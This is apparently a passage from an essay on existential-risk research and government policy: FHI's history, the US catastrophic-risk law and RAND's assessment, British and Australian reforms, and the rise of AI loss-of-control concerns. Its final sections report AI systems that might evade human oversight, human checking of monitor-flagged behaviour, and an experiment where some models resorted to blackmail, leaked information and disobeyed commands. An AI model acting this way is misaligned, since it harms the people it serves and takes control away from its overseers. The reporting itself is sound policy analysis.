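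In its first few years, the institute concentrated on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union would fund it. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the director and three researchers sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills. A 2008 conference began to form a community around global catastrophic risks. The following year, Bostrom started a book on existential risk, but its chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest and became the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. By then, AI had become one of the institute's main subjects.

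Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator, became its first executive director.

Between 2005 and 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) received 60% of its funding through the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Sandberg lists no defence ministry or intelligence agency among the main funders. Kahn's colleagues had studied nuclear war because the air force needed to plan for one, but nobody in government was waiting for Bostrom's results.

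### The preference for neglected questions

FHI's criteria for choosing subjects led it away from defence. Its staff looked for questions that were critically important to humanity's future, that other people neglected, and that somebody had some idea how to answer. Sandberg writes that they thought many worthy topics were best left to others. Nuclear strategy was an obvious one to leave, since governments and universities already employed many people to study it. But few security specialists were asking how rivalry between states affects the chance of human extinction, so the field still contained neglected questions.

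The concern for future generations had a similar effect. Researchers who think most of the loss lies in the death of the last survivors will rank dangers by how likely they are to cause human extinction. On Ord's estimates, that puts AI and engineered pandemics far above nuclear war. Great-power conflict is easy to leave off such a list because it mainly makes other dangers worse and has no separate way of causing extinction. Ord dealt with this in *The Precipice* by calling great-power war a "risk factor".

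The institute's researchers often used simple models to study conflict between actors. One is the "unilateralist's curse", which applies when any single actor can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose ten laboratories discover how to make a dangerous virus, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the method is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The remedy is for each laboratory to defer to the group, or for all of them to set up an institution to coordinate their decisions. In a model of competition between AI developers, a winner-takes-all race can reward haste over caution.

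Such models are useful because they apply to laboratories, companies and states alike. But because they are so general, they cannot explain why a ministry ignores its own scientists or how an alliance restrains one of its members, questions that scholars of bureaucracy and security routinely study.

Other work at FHI would have been directly useful to a defence ministry. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand examined what happens when the chance of a mistake in a calculation is larger than the probability it is meant to estimate. If *X* is a disaster and *A* means that the calculation is sound, then:

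P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a safety study puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study contains a serious error, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the study's figure. The three researchers applied this reasoning to fears about particle accelerators, but it also applies when an official dismisses a risk because it seems to fall below a cut-off of 1 in 100,000.

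FHI researchers also used fossil evidence to argue that natural hazards account for little of the danger to humanity and human activity for most of it. This made government behaviour central to the subject, but security theorists were slow to study existential risk. Hobson and Corry describe Sears's article on existential security, which appeared 18 years after Bostrom's first paper, as one of the first systematic efforts to relate existential risk to security theory.

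The neglect was never total, and it lessened after 2017, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe started a programme at FHI on the governance of AI. Its members studied China's AI capabilities and the failure of the Baruch Plan. The institute's staff also remembered the Cold War, and discussed AI safety in a seminar room named after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer credited with preventing an accidental nuclear war in 1983.

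### Measuring the field

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic count of the field's publications. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They then used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. They gave widely cited works less weight so that a few famous texts would not make unrelated documents look similar.

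About half the documents had too little in common with the rest to be grouped. The researchers, who all had experience in the field, also discarded groups on unrelated subjects, such as the risk an illness poses to a patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

Existential risk research grew from about 10 publications in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, though some mention the risks only in passing. Output dipped in 2020 in every area except pandemics, probably because researchers turned to Covid-19. AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change for slightly less. Other topics include food security, governance and biotechnology.

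Nuclear war has no cluster of its own in the review by Jehn and colleagues, who also found no document that explicitly examined great-power conflict as a global catastrophic risk. Diplomats have given nuclear war more attention. An earlier study by Boyd and Wilson, which the review cites, found that 69% of the references to existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library concerned nuclear war.

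These results depend on the search terms. Climate scientists who model nuclear winter seldom describe their subject as a global catastrophic risk, and Sears's 2021 article on great powers uses the term existential "threats". The search also missed much of the technical work on AI, which researchers often publish on internet forums. The missing nuclear cluster is therefore good evidence that two groups of researchers who study how civilisation might end rarely cite the same works, but it does not show that nobody studies nuclear danger.

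Authorship is also concentrated. Researchers in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications. About three-quarters of the authors are men, including the ten most prolific. Many of those ten worked at FHI, the Cambridge centre or one of two small organisations, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. The United States and Britain also have large and comparatively open communities of defence experts, so geographic distance does not explain why the fields had so little contact.

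### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Some of the sharpest criticism of the field came from its own members. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose. Kemp later co-wrote the review by Jehn and colleagues, so its calls for a more diverse field are not wholly independent support for the earlier paper.

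Cremer and Kemp criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism and longtermism with total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the total amount of well-being. This approach holds that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, that losing that future would be an existential catastrophe, and that preventing the loss is an overwhelming duty. Cremer and Kemp objected that this builds a moral theory into what should be an analysis of risk. Under Bostrom's definition, extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress are both existential catastrophes. They doubted that many people would regard the two as equivalent. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

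They also accused the field of ignoring methods that other risk researchers use. Disaster researchers commonly separate a hazard from people's exposure and vulnerability to it. In a pandemic, the hazard is the virus, exposure depends on how many people encounter it, and vulnerability depends on their health and the state of the hospitals. Governments clearly influence exposure and vulnerability, so this method gives researchers more reason to study institutions than a list of hazards and their probabilities does.

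Critics objected that the field's funding came from too few sources. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on similar risks, began with $10 million from Elon Musk. Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre, and FHI received money from Musk and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation created by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given more than $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, not all of it related to existential risk. Cremer and Kemp thought it undemocratic to tie a subject that affects everybody to the beliefs of a powerful and unrepresentative minority. Cremer later wrote that colleagues had worried the paper might cost its authors and their institutions funding.

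One objection to the paper is that many people in the field do not hold all of these beliefs. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged this and said they were criticising an "ideal type", much as people speak of capitalism although no two capitalist countries are alike. They pointed out that Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while an alternative framework from 2018 had only 24. The older papers had had more time to collect citations, but the difference is too large for age alone to explain.

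Supporters of the field also argue that its practical advice does not depend on its most unusual beliefs. Ord gives several moral reasons for preventing extinction, including duties to past generations. Seth Baum, the most prolific author in the field's foundational literature, has argued that most measures against global catastrophes are worthwhile for the sake of people in the near future. In a 2023 paper, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made a similar case using the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to other policies. Cremer and Kemp reply that such reasons do not establish strong longtermism. Their objection matters in a debate about ethics, but a defence ministry needs only to accept that preventing extinction is worth some money.

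Sandberg's history suggests that private money gave the institute more freedom. Academic grants had forced the staff to study things they thought unimportant, and unrestricted gifts let them choose their own topics. This only partly answers the criticism of the donors. A donor who already shares an institute's outlook doesn't need to direct its work, and researchers with a different outlook may never get the money to start one.

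### Advice to governments

FHI's staff spoke to public officials regularly. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015, and eight researchers presented their work to the British Parliament over the years. Ord and a colleague contributed a chapter on emerging technologies to the 2014 annual report of Britain's chief scientific adviser. In 2017 staff helped produce a report on diplomacy and existential risk with Finland's foreign ministry, and one attended a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers gave several governments tailored forecasts of how the disease would spread. Some junior staff worked temporarily inside government as technology advisers.

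Ord perhaps had the widest audience. He advised the UN secretary-general's office, and Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* in a 2021 speech to the General Assembly. That year FHI co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience.

Most of these audiences were legislators, diplomats or civil scientists. An exception was the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, which heard from Dafoe. Sandberg's record also consists largely of invitations and mentions, which show that officials were willing to listen. It contains much less evidence that they changed their decisions as a result.

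### People, money and ideas

Jason Matheny moved between the two fields more than almost anyone. He worked at FHI early in his career, and in 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. In 2009 he joined IARPA, the agency that funds research for American intelligence services, and he later became its director. Sandberg credits him with starting the forecasting tournaments that led to "superforecasting", the identification of people unusually good at predicting world events. Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House from 2021, and became president of RAND in 2022.

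Funding also linked existential risk research to security policy. Open Philanthropy, FHI's most important funder, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. It also paid $55 million to establish the Georgetown centre, about three times the value of its 2018 grant to FHI. It is now called Coefficient Giving and, like Tallinn, supports RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division.

RAND describes the division's subject as "consequential challenges to civilization and global security". The division covers AI, biological threats, climate change and strategic competition. It has one centre for the security of AI and another for the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Other centres study China, American grand strategy and the long-term future of humanity. The division therefore combines topics familiar to FHI's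 philosophers with topics familiar to defence planners.

Some ideas spread into government more easily than others. Forecasting tournaments spread easily because any intelligence agency wants better predictions, whatever it thinks about future generations. So did research on semiconductors and China's technology policy, which became specialities of the Georgetown centre. Agencies had no similar use for the belief that preventing extinction should be a global priority. Donors who held that belief could pay for research on AI and security, and former FHI staff could carry it out, but officials could use the results to compete with China and ignore why the research was funded.

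The RAND division shows that the broader idea did find some place in a security institution, and RAND researchers also wrote the catastrophic risk assessment that Congress requested in 2022. But people and money seem to have moved more easily than ideas, largely because a new employee or a grant can fit into an agency's existing work, while taking extinction seriously might require changing that work.

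### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI closed because of a long conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and no published account suggests that its security work played a part. It peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic. It had outgrown the faculty that housed it and employed far more people from other disciplines than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director quoted by Ough, said that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

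The institute wanted to hire quickly and work with companies, but the university's procedures were slow. Staff joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into their account. The faculty complained, among other things, that staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's email system. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

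In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, which left much of the £13.3 million grant unspent. Administrative obstacles also prevented the Covid-19 forecasting team from accepting money to expand its project worldwide. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and had neglected relations with the university.

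FHI's position worsened in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him during an investigation, then concluded that August that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Later that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom said the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

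The published history mostly gives FHI's side. Sandberg worked there for 18 years, Ough's article appeared in a magazine that receives money from FHI's largest donor, and the chair of the faculty declined to comment. Even so, Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional academic style, outlived FHI in the same faculty. FHI struggled with a philosophy faculty's paperwork, so it would probably have found a defence ministry's rules on secrecy and staff vetting even harder.

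After the closure, the staff dispersed but largely continued their work. Ord moved to AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had also founded, and Sandberg joined a new centre for the study of long-term futures. Others went to think tanks, government agencies and AI companies. Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety at FHI, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Dafoe's programme, then FHI's largest team, had already left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

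## What happened when governments set out to assess catastrophic risk

Existential risk researchers had been briefing officials for years when the US Congress ordered the federal government to study the subject in 2022. The American attempt went further than those in Britain, where a think tank and a House of Lords committee had already pressed for changes to the existing risk assessment, and in Australia, where advocates tried to get a review of the intelligence agencies to consider catastrophic risk.

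### The American law

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) began as a separate bill on 23 June 2022. Congress passed it that December as part of the annual defence authorisation act, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management*. Legislators often attach other bills to the defence act because it passes almost every year. Congress gave the work on catastrophic risk to the Department of Homeland Security and its Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads disaster relief, rather than to the Pentagon.

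Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of homeland security and FEMA's administrator must coordinate their assessment with senior representatives of many other officials and agencies. The officials include the president's national security adviser, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and those responsible for arms control and nuclear warheads. The agencies include the FBI, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the departments of health, energy, commerce, transportation and the interior.

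The list leaves out the director of national intelligence and the CIA, although they would be responsible for finding a secret biological weapons programme. It also leaves out the Department of Agriculture, although in a nuclear war famine could kill more people than the blasts. The list is only the required minimum, and Homeland Security may invite anyone else it considers appropriate.

The secretary had to send Congress a report by 23 December 2023 and must send another every ten years. Each report must include:

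- expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately;
- an analysis of the most worrying individual threats, with separate estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible";
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones;
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why;
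- an account of what limits the assessment, and proposals for doing it better.

On paper, this removes several of the filters in the British method. Congress asked for a 30-year outlook, while British officials now use two or five years, and it wanted the list to include the improbable dangers that British officials leave out.

### A response plan without the armed forces

The law also covers the aftermath of a catastrophe. It requires Homeland Security and FEMA to add an annex to each of the federal agencies' joint operational plans for emergencies. Each annex must set out a strategy for meeting the basic needs of American civilians, through measures such as public alerts, larger domestic supplies of essential goods and relief agreements with allies.

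The U.S. Code also requires planners to assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, possibly including power, water, transport, communications and hospitals. They must assume that state and local governments have been hit equally hard or can barely function. They must also assume that the armed forces cannot give much help, either because they are fighting a physical or cyber conflict or because the catastrophe has disabled them too.

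American planners usually expect troops, aircraft and army engineers to help after the worst disasters, so the last assumption makes them consider a much harder case. That assumption is realistic for a nuclear war but less so for a supervolcano, which might leave most military units intact. The assumptions also conflict with other parts of the law, which require the strategy to explain how the federal government will work with state governments and their National Guards, even though planners must assume that those governments may hardly exist.

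FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex, and Homeland Security must report to Congress within a year of that exercise. The law sets no deadline for the annex itself, so if nobody writes it, neither the exercise nor the report is ever due.

A closing clause in the law gives the secretary of homeland security no new authority except to coordinate and prepare the assessments and reports. The department can therefore ask the Pentagon for its studies of nuclear war, but the law does not let it order new ones, change targeting plans or regulate a laboratory. Congress did ask the department to recommend further powers that agencies might need to carry out the response strategy.

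### RAND's assessment

Homeland Security and FEMA gave the analysis to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) appeared about ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress. It covers artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The law refers to "emerging technologies" in general, but the researchers considered only AI and synthetic biology, and treated synthetic biology as a cause of pandemics.

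The team searched for studies published between January 2013 and September 2023 and used only unclassified, non-sensitive work. This allowed the whole assessment to be published, but it excluded the government's secret knowledge of foreign weapons programmes. The cut-off date matters most for AI, where the 2023 literature was soon out of date.

For each hazard, the researchers asked how it could cause a catastrophe, how severe the effects would be, how good the evidence is, and what people could do. They considered four kinds of harm. They rated the first, mortality, on a scale from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more", which distinguishes between disasters that would all get the top score for deaths in Britain. The other three were damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.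 They included these because a disaster with relatively few deaths could still bring down a society.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Extinction named as a possible result in the summary? | Trend over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain | No, but it names "human disempowerment" | Rising, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroid or comet | About once in 10 million years for an object 3 km wide | Yes | Constant or falling |
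| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | No | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Yes | Rising |
| Pandemic | Natural outbreaks becoming more likely; little evidence on engineered ones | No | Rising |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | No | Constant |

The answers about extinction partly reflect the law's narrow definition of existential risk, which does not cover permanent human disempowerment by AI. The summary also omits some detail, such as the researchers' statement in the supervolcano chapter that the indirect effects of an eruption could in some circumstances include mass extinction.

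The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., an early reader of the assessment, focused mainly on climate change. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke (2024) welcomed the assessment and concluded from it that climate change "is not an existential risk". He quoted a passage on health that uses the death of a quarter of the world's population, about two billion people, as a possible threshold for a global catastrophe. RAND's researchers had found no published study suggesting that climate change could kill that many people in a single event, and thought that even the total over a century would be lower.

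Pielke's conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence he cites. Willis and colleagues wrote that warming above 4°C could be catastrophic, although they considered it unlikely. They also had little confidence that anyone understands how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilisation or extinction, and they concentrated on direct effects. Their work gives good reason to doubt that climate change alone would kill everyone, but it is less informative about what might happen if climate change contributed to a war or famine.

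### The missing 30-year estimate

RAND's researchers did not produce the combined 30-year estimate that Congress had put first. The tasks they listed as having taken on include estimates for individual hazards, where feasible, but no overall figure. The law allows the feasibility exception only for individual threats.

They gave two main reasons for not concentrating on probabilities. First, the evidence for several hazards is too thin, because the danger is new, last occurred in the distant past or depends on processes that scientists poorly understand. The usual remedy is to question experts systematically and combine their judgements, but the team doubted this would work for the newest risks. Second, they thought that ranking such different dangers by a single number "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

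The range of estimates for nuclear war shows how hard it was to estimate the total risk. If the risk is constant, an 80% chance over a century is equivalent to a 38% chance over 30 years. Nuclear war alone could therefore contribute anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third, and the total also had to include five other hazards. Ord's estimate for existential catastrophes only, one in six per century, works out at about 5% over 30 years. An official who sent Congress either figure would have had trouble defending it.

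But Congress had asked only for expert estimates and an account of their uncertainty, not a precise forecast. A wide range of estimates would have shown legislators which hazards the experts disagree about profoundly. Without any figures, it is hard to decide how much money to spend on each danger. The researchers did collect other people's estimates for nuclear war, so they objected to relying on such numbers, not to printing them.

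The assessment does give usable figures for hazards with a good physical record. An eruption of the largest kind has an annual chance of about 6.7 in 100,000, or 0.2% over 30 years, which is nearly seven times the cut-off in the British methodology paper. Ord's much lower figure for supervolcanoes covers only eruptions that cause an existential catastrophe. Together, the two estimates imply that about one supereruption in 67 would cause such a catastrophe. A department would therefore include supervolcanoes if it screened hazards by the chance of an eruption, but not if it screened them by the chance of extinction.

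The team used storylines instead of probabilities. A storyline traces how a disaster would unfold and where people could intervene. Their example was a solar storm that threatens the electricity grid. Shutting systems down automatically when a warning arrives could interrupt the cause of the damage. Spare transformers would make the damage less severe, and food stores would help people survive until engineers restored the power. A planner can use this information without knowing how likely the storm is.

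### What RAND recommended

The researchers advised the United States and other countries to build risk assessment into how they manage these dangers, fund a coordinated research programme, write plans where the evidence is good enough, expand international cooperation, and adapt their planning to uncertainty that research cannot remove.

The researchers charted the hazards by the geographic extent of the damage and the quality of the evidence. They said FEMA and other agencies could start planning for dangers that are well understood and fairly local, such as small asteroids, stronger hurricanes and the regional effects of an eruption. For engineered pandemics and highly capable AI that does not share human aims, which are global and poorly understood, they suggested scenarios, exercises and more research. This division is sensible for an agency that has to spend money well, but it means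 that the dangers most likely to end humanity, on Ord's estimates, are among the last to get a plan.

To soften this, the assessment recommends a portfolio of measures. Some, such as food stocks, shelters and a government that can keep working, would help after many disasters, including a nuclear war or an asteroid strike. Others, such as deflecting an asteroid, deal with only one danger.

Some of the options also work against each other. The assessment's options for reducing the risk from nuclear war include fewer weapons and lower international tension, but also "counterforce", which means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces to limit the damage they can do. A country that builds up its ability to make such attacks gives its rival a reason to add missiles or to fire them sooner. Listing the options does not resolve this conflict, and neither Homeland Security nor FEMA has the power to choose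 between them.

### What the government had done by late 2026

The assessment exists, but it is unclear whether Homeland Security has met its duty to report to Congress. RAND's researchers wrote that their work would inform FEMA's response to the law and did not necessarily represent the department's opinion, but Pielke described the assessment as the department's own publication. If it was meant as the official report, it was late and lacked the combined estimate. If it was only background for that report, the department has published no obvious successor.

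| Duty | Deadline | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | None separate from the report | RAND published its analysis in 2024 |
| Report to Congress | 23 December 2023 | No separate official report is evident |
| Add the response annex | None | No public sign of completion |
| Hold the exercise | A year after the annex | No exercise publicly tied to the law |
| Report on the exercise | A year after the exercise | Not yet due unless the exercise took place |

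Outsiders cannot be sure about the annex, because FEMA keeps some of its operational plans off public systems for security reasons. A large national exercise began in April 2026 to test how federal, state and private bodies coordinate their response. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, did not connect the exercise with the catastrophic risk law. It reported that the government had no formal system for tracking the lessons of such exercises.

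FEMA was meanwhile under threat of abolition. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a "full-scale review" of the agency by a council under the secretaries of homeland security and defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026) recounts that Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, repeated the president's call to eliminate FEMA "as it exists today" and transfer more of its responsibilities to other levels of government. The council's final report, approved on 7 May 2026, made milder recommendations, including a smaller staff with more employees outside Washington and a larger role for states in managing rebuilding money. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service, staff cuts had worsened FEMA's shortages.

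A bill in the House of Representatives would remove the agency from Homeland Security and make it independent. The House transport committee approved it by 57 votes to 3 in September 2025, but as of July 2026 it had no companion bill in the Senate. Supporters argue that combining disaster relief with national security has weakened disaster relief. The bill would also put the secretary and the administrator in separate organizations, although the catastrophic risk law relies on them to work together: the secretary must give Congress the assessment, and the administrator leads the exercise.

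In September 2026 FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as the strategic coordination of emergency services, with the aim of saving lives, protecting property and keeping operations running (Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). The definition does not mention reducing risks before a disaster. An annex on keeping civilians alive would still fit it, but much of RAND's advice would not.

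The administration also wants its reforms to shift more of the work to states, which may suit storms and floods. But for catastrophes, the law Congress passed tells planners to assume that state governments have largely stopped functioning.

Homeland Security was already late in December 2023, more than a year before the review began, so none of this fully explains the missed deadline. The restructuring makes it harder to catch up, and Congress set no penalty for delay.

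### Two British reports

Britain already had a national risk assessment, so reformers there tried to change it. In June 2021 Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther published *Future Proof* through the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They proposed a chief risk officer for the whole government and an independent institute for extreme risks. They also wanted suppliers of made-to-order DNA to screen requests for dangerous pathogens, and the government to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

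The idea of a chief risk officer comes from banks and insurers, where someone who does not run the business checks the risks its managers take. In the British government, a lead department is responsible for each risk and also judges its own preparations. A department has little reason to draw attention to its own failures, and a risk that spans several departments may have no effective owner.

The Lords committee that had questioned Blagden and Harwood published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. Its chairman, Lord Arbuthnot, was a former defence minister. The committee also recommended a chief risk officer to head a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience, and a risk assessment that looked more than two years ahead. Its report put more weight than *Future Proof* did on general resilience, the ability to cope with disasters nobody has predicted.

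Ministers adopted some of this in a weaker form. Their Resilience Framework of December 2022 created a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament an annual statement on risk. The new post gave one official a view across government, but not the independence the reformers wanted, because the Cabinet Office also runs the assessment. The five-year period for non-malicious risks and the later Chronic Risks Analysis partly provided the longer view the committee wanted. Ministers did not create the proposed institute.

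*Future Proof* had mixed results on technology too. The government issued guidance on DNA screening in 2024 but left it voluntary. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised to maintain human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons however it used AI. That commitment is narrower than excluding AI from the nuclear weapons system.

It is hard to know how much the two reports influenced the changes that followed. Both appeared during the Covid-19 pandemic, when ministers had a strong reason to review their preparations anyway. Officials mostly made changes that fitted the existing system, such as a longer period and a new senior post, and did not accept an outside body that could tell departments they were wrong.

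### Australia's intelligence review

Australian advocates approached the intelligence agencies directly. The government had asked two former senior officials, Heather Smith and Richard Maude, to carry out the 2024 Independent Intelligence Review, one of a series held every few years. The advocates hoped it would consider what the agencies should do about global catastrophic risk. Such a review can change an agency's priorities without a new law, so one favourable recommendation might have achieved a lot.

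The public version of the review appeared in March 2025 with 67 recommendations, mainly on staffing, technology, economic security, coordination between agencies, and readiness for a crisis or conflict. It did not accept the proposal, and none of its recommendations gave an agency the job of assessing global catastrophic risk. The classified version may go further.

Rovner would probably approve, since he thinks intelligence agencies should stick to other governments' secrets. His argument is weaker if no other institution takes on the work. Australia has had a single national emergency management agency since 2022, but the review had no authority over it and could not pass the question to it.

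### Civil agencies and defence bodies

In both countries that acted, civilian institutions did most of the work. Britain's Cabinet Office coordinates its assessment across government, and defence officials contribute to the parts on hostile states. Under the American law, defence leaders had a formal place in the consultation, and the report went to the armed services committees as well as the committees that oversee homeland security and FEMA. But there is little sign that the Pentagon shaped the analysis. When RAND's researchers thanked officials and gave their department, it was always Homeland Security, FEMA or the health department. This is weak evidence, because the researchers also thanked many people without naming them.

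Civil agencies were a reasonable choice for planning a response. They know how to move food, warn the public and keep essential services running, and they can publish much of what they learn. But preventing several of these dangers depends on decisions made by other institutions. FEMA can stockpile food for the survivors of a nuclear war, but the president, the Pentagon and the State Department decide how many warheads the country keeps and what it offers Russia or China in return for reductions.

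## Artificial intelligence as a risk that security institutions did take up

In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said his officers were considering AI systems that might escape human control. A year later President Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a federal task force on AI, and in November 2026 Britain's prime minister asked other countries to agree that humans must stay in control of AI. Apart from nuclear war, no other danger that existential risk researchers study has had so much attention from people this senior. An explanation of why security institutions neglect such dangers should also account for this exception.

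Security institutions took up three concerns about AI. The first is competition, in which a rival state gains a military or economic advantage from better AI. The second is misuse, in which criminals, terrorists or hostile governments use AI to do harm. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. Competition and misuse involve a human adversary, so they met the usual conditions for a security threat from the start, unlike loss of control, which worries existential risk researchers most.

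### How the concern reached governments

The United States first took up AI as a matter of competition with China, which did not require anyone to believe that AI might end humanity. In 2018 Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which urged the country in its 2021 final report to stay ahead of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of the most advanced AI training chips to China.

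Security institutions were slower to take up the risk of losing control of AI. Alan Turing speculated in the early 1950s that machines might eventually take control, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wide audience in 2014. Several people who founded or ran leading AI companies took it seriously. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, ministers wanted to meet these people, and heard from them about the risk of extinction as well as about their products. In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement after the meeting included "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Days later the same three executives signed a one-sentence declaration that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

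Some researchers moved into government. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, became chief technology officer of the institute that Sunak created to test AI models.

### Britain's change of vocabulary

In October 2023 the Government Office for Science concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from badly controlled AI, although many experts thought such a threat very unlikely. This reasoning is close to Bostrom's standard for what counts as a risk, and almost the opposite of the rule that keeps extreme scenarios off the national risk register.

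The word "existential" soon became less prominent. Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park that November, where the attending governments, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety. The declaration warns of intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing. It mentions catastrophic harm but not extinction, which probably made it easier for so many governments to sign.

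At the summit Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. On 14 February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute, to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". Ministers announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse and said it would not work on freedom of speech. Three days earlier Britain had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's communiqué, which dealt mainly with inclusion and sustainability.

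The new name brought the institute closer to defence and intelligence, but its work on loss of control continued. According to the House of Lords Library, one of its teams designs procedures to stop AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people check behaviour that an automated monitor has flagged. Another funds research into making systems follow human intentions. This work continued through a change of government and a narrowing of the institute's remit, in which ministers dropped the subjects furthest from security.

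### MI5 and the missing adversary

Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, raised the risk of losing control of AI in his annual speech on threats on 16 October 2025. He first described familiar dangers, saying that terrorists were using AI for propaganda and to study targets, and that hostile states were using it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyber attacks (Insurance Journal, 2025). He then turned to the risk that AI systems acting on their own "may evade human oversight". He said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film and that AI might never "mean" to harm anyone, but that it would be reckless to ignore the possibility.

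McCallum introduced the subject by recalling that MI5 had spent more than a century outwitting "our human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries", as quoted by The Independent. The remark suggests that an intelligence service can take up a danger that has no enemy behind it by thinking of the AI system itself as something like an enemy, since people who catch spies are already familiar with evasion.

This approach covers only part of the problem. The House of Lords Library distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human control, either by design or because they are misaligned, meaning they behave in ways that conflict with human intentions. In one experiment the briefing mentions, researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in a simulated company, and some models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands.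 In the passive kind, people stop supervising AI systems because the decisions are too fast or obscure to follow, because they trust the systems too much, or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can oversee. A counter-intelligence service has obvious skills for dealing with the active kind but few for the passive kind, which security institutions might even cause themselves by adopting AI quickly.

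### Where officials register the risk

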